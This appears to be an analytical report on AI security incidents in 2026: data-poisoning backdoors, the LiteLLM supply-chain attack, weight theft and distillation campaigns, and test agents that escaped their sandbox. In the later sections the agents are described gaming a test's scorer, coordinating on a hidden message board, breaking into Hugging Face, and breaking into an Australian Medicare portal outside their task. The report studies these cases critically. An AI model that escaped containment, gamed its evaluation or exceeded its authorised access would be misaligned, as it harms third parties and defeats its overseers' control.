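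It is less clear whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive until release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they planted theirs after the first stage. Souly and colleagues also didn't try to make an agent take a harmful action, such as approving a forged invoice. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass a model's safety training than to make a model produce gibberish.

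Attackers who poison training data also have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This gives defenders an advantage they lack with prompt injection, where attackers can adapt to each defence, but it helps only if the developer carries out these inspections and knows what to look for.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program switch between AI models from different companies. An office assistant might use it to send routine summaries to a cheap model and difficult questions to an expensive one. LiteLLM needs the access keys for each company's service. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Sonatype pointed out that its access to these keys makes LiteLLM valuable to thieves.

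On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The attack had begun at another company:

1. Attackers broke into Aqua Security, which makes a free security scanner called Trivy. Aqua replaced its passwords and keys after disclosing the incident on 1 March, but not all at the same moment. It believes the attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.
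2. On 19 March, TeamPCP added malicious code to Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, automatically installed the compromised Trivy to check LiteLLM for security problems.
4. The scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing tools, and the malicious code copied the publishing credentials stored there.
5. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

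LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe their part of this sequence in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The attackers never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a programmer who inspected it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted what they found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also tried to spread to connected machines and install a program that would let the attackers return. The later of the two versions ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

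A mistake in that version exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python program, which started the malware again, and the copies multiplied until they crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in a programming editor depended on LiteLLM and had fetched the new version automatically. An engineer traced the problem with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the company reported it to PyPI. Without the mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

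### How long it lasted and whom it affected

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably better, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published its report nine days later. Its download count can't be combined with LiteLLM's 40-minute estimate, because that would mean almost 3,000 downloads a minute. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute.

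Downloads can outnumber victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. Companies that had set their software to use a specific older version of LiteLLM were safe, as were those that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies. Many others had left the choice of version open. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions.

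In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructions of who was exposed and said they needed independent checking. The build system figure is more than three times PyPI's download count, so most of those systems can't have downloaded the malicious versions directly from PyPI.

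Soon after the attack, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, told people to expect more breach disclosures, intrusions and extortion attempts in the coming weeks (Infosecurity Magazine, *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*, 2026). He gave a rough timeframe but no probability, and the forecast proved broadly right. About a week later Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and called itself one of thousands of affected companies. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, described this as the first official disclosure by a victim. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and identity documents.

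Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the intruders had obtained some customers' datasets. These reports concern theft, but an intruder able to alter such data could use a software break-in to poison a model. Souly and colleagues had raised the similar possibility that attackers might infiltrate contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

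### Precautions before and after the attack

Some useful defences existed before March. In 2024, PyPI had introduced a button for reporting malware, which 13 people used to report the malicious versions. It also offered short-lived publishing credentials, which limit how long a thief can use them. LiteLLM adopted these only after the attack. The company also separated its security scans from its publishing tools and began specifying exact versions of the outside software it uses.

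PyPI now advises programmers to wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have protected them from both malicious versions of LiteLLM. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless programmers make an exception for them, and it relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait. One of the people who found the LiteLLM malware had installed the package within minutes of its release.

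In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, releasing a malicious version that stole cloud credentials and keys for AI services (Socket, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised*, 2026). This time they also compromised the Docker images, which had been safe in March. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had obtained access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep their code, and used them to both submit and approve the malicious packages.

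### Malicious models and packages

Models can also carry ordinary malware. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that AI agents later broke into. Many of these models may never have harmed anyone. Many developers save models in a Python format called pickle, and the malware exploited the fact that pickle files can contain commands that run as soon as someone opens them. An employee who loaded such a model just to try it out could give an attacker control of the computer, whatever answers the model gave. Smith and Ingram report that researchers were still finding models that used the same trick in early 2025, despite new safeguards. They attribute this partly to a shortage of alternative formats and partly to developers who care more about a model's performance than its security.

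Smith and Ingram also describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. Attackers uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as one that test versions of PyTorch needed. The installation program installed PyPI's copy instead of the genuine one, and the fake package sent usernames and files to the attackers. The attack was a close precedent for the theft of credentials through LiteLLM more than three years later.

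### Why poisoning has few confirmed cases

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 35.2% of 500 recorded attacks on AI exploited weaknesses in data. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini and colleagues, because such weaknesses include more than poisoning and the paper doesn't separate crimes from research demonstrations.

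Poisoning may simply be rare. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for websites whose owner and images had both changed. In one dataset they found a single match, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and in the other they found nothing malicious. This is evidence that poisoning is rare, but it covers only one method and only the period up to 2022, before their paper made the method public.

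Poisoning may also be common but hard to detect. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and by then the page it came from may be gone. Even the LiteLLM malware, which was active on thousands of machines, was discovered partly because of a programming error. But attackers gain nothing from a backdoor until they use it, and if criminals were doing so often, some victims would probably have traced their losses to a model that failed in the same strange way each time. A few such failures, though, could easily be mistaken for ordinary model errors.

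I find the most convincing explanation in the attacker's alternatives.

A thief who steals passwords through a software package can use them the same day, while a poisoner has to publish documents, wait months for a developer to collect them and train a model, and then find a company that uses it. The poisoner must also get the trigger in front of the assistant, for example in an email, and anyone who can do that can try an ordinary prompt injection instead. TeamPCP's choice of targets fits this explanation. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through security tools and Telnyx, a package for communications services, so the group was evidently looking for credentials wherever it could find them. A government that wanted to influence a widely used model for years would have more reason to accept the delay.

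To tell these explanations apart, researchers could plant harmless backdoors in some models and ask a separate team to find them, which would show how often the team's search method works. If the method found 90% of the planted backdoors and then found none in 100 models already in use, the true share of backdoored models would probably be below about 3.3%, at a 95% confidence level and assuming that real backdoors are no harder to find than planted ones. That result would suggest that backdoors are rare, while finding several would mean that poor detection had hidden the problem.

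Neither result would show why criminals avoid poisoning. Messages seized from criminal groups might, if members had discussed it and decided that using stolen passwords was easier. If poisoning increased as short-lived credentials and waiting periods made software attacks harder, that would also suggest criminals had avoided it because they had easier options.

Until such evidence exists, a forecaster who relies on past incidents would put the chance of a confirmed poisoning attack in the coming year close to zero. If criminals avoid poisoning only because software is easier to attack, that forecast could become outdated as software security improves. If poisoning is already common but hidden, the forecast could be right about confirmed attacks but still miss the hidden ones.

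## Theft and copying of AI models

Attackers who want a model's abilities for themselves can steal its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This usually means breaking into the developer's network or getting help from an insider. They can also ask the model many questions through its public interface and train another model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, and it requires accounts but no break-in.

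### What the thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, compares the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, or how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

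The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. The developer can't screen requests to the stolen copy, watch for misuse or close the thief's account. The model would still refuse some requests because the developer trained it to, but someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

Distillation gives the thief less than stealing the model itself. The distiller sends the target model, known as the teacher, thousands or millions of prompts focused on an ability such as programming. A second model, the student, then learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, just as models learn from ordinary text. The teacher can also score the student's answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from the results. The distiller still needs a reasonably good model to start from and plenty of chips, and the resulting imitation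 is best at whatever the prompts covered.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that the student model is unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that wants better programming answers has no reason to collect refusals. But the student isn't trained on the answers that the teacher refuses to give. It mostly learns general skills, such as finding flaws in code, and its developers decide which uses of those skills it should refuse.

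Companies and officials sometimes mean different things by "safeguards". Anthropic was worried about losing protections against bioweapons and cyber attacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, complained in April 2026 about the loss of guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

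Researchers have also recovered real weights through a public interface. RAND cites a team that extracted one component of several OpenAI models this way, the table that links tokens to numbers. Some of RAND's experts thought extracting a whole model this way would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) and 6 government security specialists. From the interviews and published material, it compiled 38 routes an attacker could use to steal weights. It found evidence that most had been used against real computer systems, and accepted a few on the experts' word. The routes range from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and include bribing employees and using a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control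 of a device. The list also includes distillation and tampering with outside code, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them |
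| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
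| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Complete isolation from outside networks except for models in use, eight layers |

The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. Eight routes were probably infeasible for everyone except the state agencies in the top two classes.

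States differ from criminals partly in holding more zero-days. Chinese law requires people who find a vulnerability to tell the state before they tell the product's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most vulnerabilities reported from China before a fix exists. A defence that holds against an attacker with 2 zero-days may fail against one with 50, which is one reason for the extra layers of defence at the higher security levels. If an attacker had an independent 50% chance of getting through each layer, he would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Real layers are seldom this independent, because one bribed administrator may be able to open several.

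In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What is known about developers' security

It is hard for outsiders to tell which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated these levels but warned that they are "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer where this was true would fall short of SL2.

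Other evidence is indirect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up about protecting the know-how behind models, says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for its lower levels. This is a guess about ordinary good practice, and it concerns know-how, which is even harder to guard than weights because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation. Work on the highest level, SL5, is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of that level into requirements for data centres.

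Two well-known models leaked before RAND published its study. Meta's Llama appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. According to RAND, at least one of them, and perhaps both, ranked among the leading models of the day. Nobody can undo such a leak. Both leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, so they are stronger evidence of the danger from insiders and partners than of the danger from foreign hackers.

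### Buying time with a traffic cap

Model weights are much larger than most files a thief might want. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models' weights took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. At 100 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to leave a network. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, the same file takes about 93 days.

The extra time helps only if someone is looking for the thief. If a security team finds half of all intruders within *h* days, and has the same chance each day of finding any who remain, the probability of catching a thief during a transfer that lasts *t* days is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*h*). A thief might shorten the transfer by first rounding the weights to shrink the file. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat worse.

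| File and cap | Time to leave | Chance of detection if the team finds half of intruders within 30 days | The same, within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2% | 0.2% |
| 250 gigabytes, 100 megabits a second | 6 hours | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 terabyte, 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 88% | 16% |
| 250 gigabytes, 1 megabit a second | 23 days | 41% | 4% |

Against criminals or a careless employee, the cap could turn a theft that would almost certainly succeed into one that would probably fail. It may achieve much less against a state because, as RAND notes, most advanced groups that break into networks remain there for years before anyone discovers them. The cap also has to limit the combined transfer rate of all the machines that hold the weights. A thief who could use 100 machines at 1 megabit a second each would again need 22 hours to copy the weights,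 and an employee who carries them out on a hard drive avoids the cap altogether.

RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. One difficulty is that a model in use has to send out its answers. A limit of one megabit a second allows roughly 31,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. That is enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second, far too few for a popular assistant. A developer could set a tight limit on the storage machines and a looser one on the public service, but the machines that run the service also hold the weights in memory.

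A cap of this kind would not stop distillation. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, which could be transferred in nine hours even at 1 megabit a second, and the developer's business requires sending text to customers.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

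Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples of reasoning for training. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In some prompts, DeepSeek requested inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

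Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for links between accounts, and found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and long series of nearly identical prompts on narrow subjects. It identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

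Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An ordinary customer might switch quickly too, but Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read this account, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. In its view, people who don't know about the distillation see Chinese progress as proof that the limits don't work. Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. They also can't tell from the totals how much the Chinese models improved. DeepSeek could have used 150,000 exchanges to improve particular skills, but that number could hardly explain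 a whole frontier model.

### The accusation from Washington

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation attacks in a memo to a House of Representatives committee the same month, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee in April. A week after the hearing, Kratsios issued a White House memo on the subject. The memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques for getting round models' restrictions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*.

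On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced a joint advisory with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (NSA, 2026), titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and say that the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

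The agencies describe several ways round the developers' restrictions. Companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and their software switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. MiniMax used prompt injection to try to get Claude Code to treat itself as a MiniMax product.

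The copying evidently continued after it was exposed in February. The advisory says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, to train its Kimi K3.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. Perhaps DeepSeek used the newer models to train later versions, or the agencies gave the wrong period. The inconsistency doesn't refute the accusation, but readers have few other details to check. The agencies may also have used the American developers' records, in which case the advisory isn't fully independent confirmation.

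### Catching distillers without punishing customers

The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. They also want providers to share information with each other, since a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each one.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists steps a provider could take next: vary its answers, shorten the reasoning it displays, or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. These measures make the copied data less valuable, and a distiller who doesn't know about them has less reason to open new accounts. But the NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers to detect such measures.

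False alarms could affect many honest customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 distillers' accounts and about 99,800 innocent ones, so about four in five of the customers who silently received worse answers would have done nothing wrong. Looking for groups of linked accounts should produce fewer false alarms. Still, a business that runs an AI agent all night shows at least one of the signs of distillation on the agencies' list, and it would not be warned that its answers had become worse.

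### Where legitimate use ends

Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and both Anthropic and the American agencies call the technique legitimate in general. Just Security distinguishes the February campaigns from normal use by their fraudulent accounts, infrastructure for avoiding detection and deliberate circumvention of defences. By this test, the offence is mostly in how the companies got the answers. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, would be unremarkable from a legitimate customer.

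The advisory applies a broader standard. It lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, but OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to get it. It also mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code to develop software. That breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions, but writing software with a programming assistant isn't distillation. Fortune (2026) noted the dispute over where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. It is also awkward for developers that trained their own models on other people's writing to object to copying in itself.

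DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed reported on them in February. China's embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The American agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't give a percentage range for "likely", as Britain's probability yardstick does. They also allege only awareness, and a government could know what its companies were doing without having asked for it.

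### How well RAND's forecast fits

RAND's study estimated what various attackers could do if they tried, but it gave no dates or probabilities of attack, so nobody can score it as a forecast in the strict sense. It warned that developers would need to start investing at once if AI progressed quickly, and it expected states to be seriously interested in frontier models. The American accusations are consistent with that expectation, though they describe companies that probably acted with a state's knowledge, while RAND's top two classes of attacker are state operations.

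RAND also listed distillation, but as one of 38 routes and with only research examples to support it. In one of its scenarios, an attacker steals an employee's credentials and resets the counters that limit a customer's use, so that they can ask enough questions. The actual distillers used the simpler method of opening more accounts. The SL3 measures include a limit on requests from the same credentials, but the distillers made only about 700 exchanges per account, so the limit would have had to be very strict to affect them.

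A developer that followed RAND's advice would have spent most of its security budget on protecting the weights, while the publicly described campaigns used distillation, which relies on ordinary requests to the model. The advice may still be right, because theft of the weights could go unreported. Distillation is easy to notice because every request passes through the developer's own systems, and American companies and officials had reasons to publicise it. Someone who copied the weights could run them in private and never contact the developer again. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and so might a developer that discovered it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

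Public evidence can't show whether distillation is more common than weight theft, or whether strong security has kept states out. Developers could make a lack of reported thefts more informative by staging thefts of their own weights, which RAND recommends from Security Level 4 (SL4) upward, and publishing how many their security teams caught. If a team missed most of the staged thefts, the fact that it had reported no real ones would be very weak evidence that none had happened.

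## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, though nobody had told them to attack it. The agents fit none of RAND's five classes of attacker, which all consist of people.

### Ten days from break-in to attribution

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public products. The agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

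Hugging Face took three days to detect the agents, according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and a day later they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to OpenAI's own presentation, cited in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

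OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that its public models and datasets had been tampered with, which could have harmed everyone who downloads them. Its staff still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Meanwhile, other agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network before the company stopped them.

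The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert. METR couldn't establish why so many ended then.

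### An attack to pass an exam

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were looking for the test's solutions and thought Hugging Face might have them (OpenAI, 2026). METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had found the answer as well. They then spent most of their effort making a cheat look legitimate, and searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer.

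OpenAI's August account is largely the same, but adds that the agents were mistaken, because the company's version of the test never checked the method. The attack therefore gained them nothing. OpenAI also found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, because the flaw that an agent was supposed to use couldn't lead to a working attack. The agents rarely gave up, and they had no approved way to report that a task was broken.

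Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that they lacked permission. One agent's recorded reasoning about the attack includes the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", and METR found others that joined after recognising that the attack was outside their task. This evidence conflicts with Fortune's (2026) conclusion that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It fits better with the statement of a Hugging Face employee, quoted in the same article, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because as far as anyone can tell the agents had no wish to harm Hugging Face.

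OpenAI set the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. The finding about motive is probably sound, because it rests on many transcripts and matches OpenAI's later analysis, but outsiders have less evidence about why nobody at OpenAI sooner stopped the agents behind the break-in.

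### Earlier cases that came out later

In its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* of 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. It was the first that the public heard of, but at least three others had already begun:

| Developer | When its agents got in | When the public learned of it | What they got into |
|---|---|---|---|
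| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Three organisations |
| Google | May | By September | Three companies |
| OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
| OpenAI | 11 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's cases involved two Claude models and an internal model, and happened during badly configured security tests. Google's Gemini also broke into real companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The Medicare case was different because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. When the agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

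A forecaster who relied on public reports on 10 July would have counted none of these cases. A count of past attacks can therefore be far too low even when the developers know about some of them. OpenAI did not yet know about the Medicare case.

### Eighty-three days

The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, American time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days later, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time, after another 29 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the total from entry to email as 84 days, but that counts from an American date to an Australian one. The times in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the total was 83 days in either country's time.

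The agent retrieved unpublished statistics, read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company said it had waited to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

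Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to a public tip inbox that Services Australia's staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The government's systems had also failed to detect the access in June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

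If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard after about 57 days instead of 83. Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that part. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face case prompted a review of what Information Age describes as "billions" of earlier training and test runs.

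### Who saw it coming

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The method did match, as security experts had long expected agents to carry out whole attacks. Britain's NCSC, however, had judged in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In most such forecasts, a person still chose the target. Brundage and colleagues expressly excluded unintended harm in 2018, and RAND's 38 routes for stealing a model all involve an attacker who wants the model.

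OpenAI's testing procedure rested on a similar assumption. The company runs tests such as ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before the public can use it. That makes sense if the main danger is a customer who misuses the model, but it doesn't protect against a model that can do harm during the test, when the safeguards are reduced.

Sinha and colleagues came closer in 2025 with their comparison to a disloyal insider. They were right about the kind of threat, but they judged the risk very low, and the first known cases came only a year later. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an AI company has a model by January 2027 that could break into other servers if it escaped. That date was about six months too late. But the scenario was about a model trying to survive and copy itself, whereas the agents in July were trying to pass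 a test.

Researchers who study cheating by AI systems best understood the motive. They use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score in a way the system's makers didn't intend. In an example OpenAI cites from a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model described a closer precedent, in which a hacking test broke down and the model used a configuration error in the test system to get the answer another way. Anyone who considered these examples alongside the rapid growth of models' hacking skills could have predicted something like the July attack, though not its date or victim.

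The most specific warnings were inside OpenAI. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and later that month an internal team noticed this and saw that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded a shared service. The managers handling it didn't know what the other team had seen, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A forecaster with access to both teams' findings could have put a high probability on another escape that month.

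METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. Logs would also allow a different kind of forecast, because a developer knows how many test runs it starts, while someone forecasting crime has to guess how many criminals there are and what they want. For example, if one run in 100 million (an invented rate) led to a break-in, two billion runs would lead to about 20 on average. Break-ins would come in clusters when runs share information, as they did in this incident. But a developer could estimate its own rate from its logs and work out how much more testing it could do before the next break-in became likely.

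### When no person ordered the attack

Planners usually start by asking who would want to attack an organisation. The Medicare portal held only general statistics, which were of little use to a thief but useful to an agent with a question about medical spending. To judge its exposure to such agents, an organisation has to ask what information they might look for in its systems. Threats of prosecution or sanctions won't deter an agent, although they may make its developer more careful.

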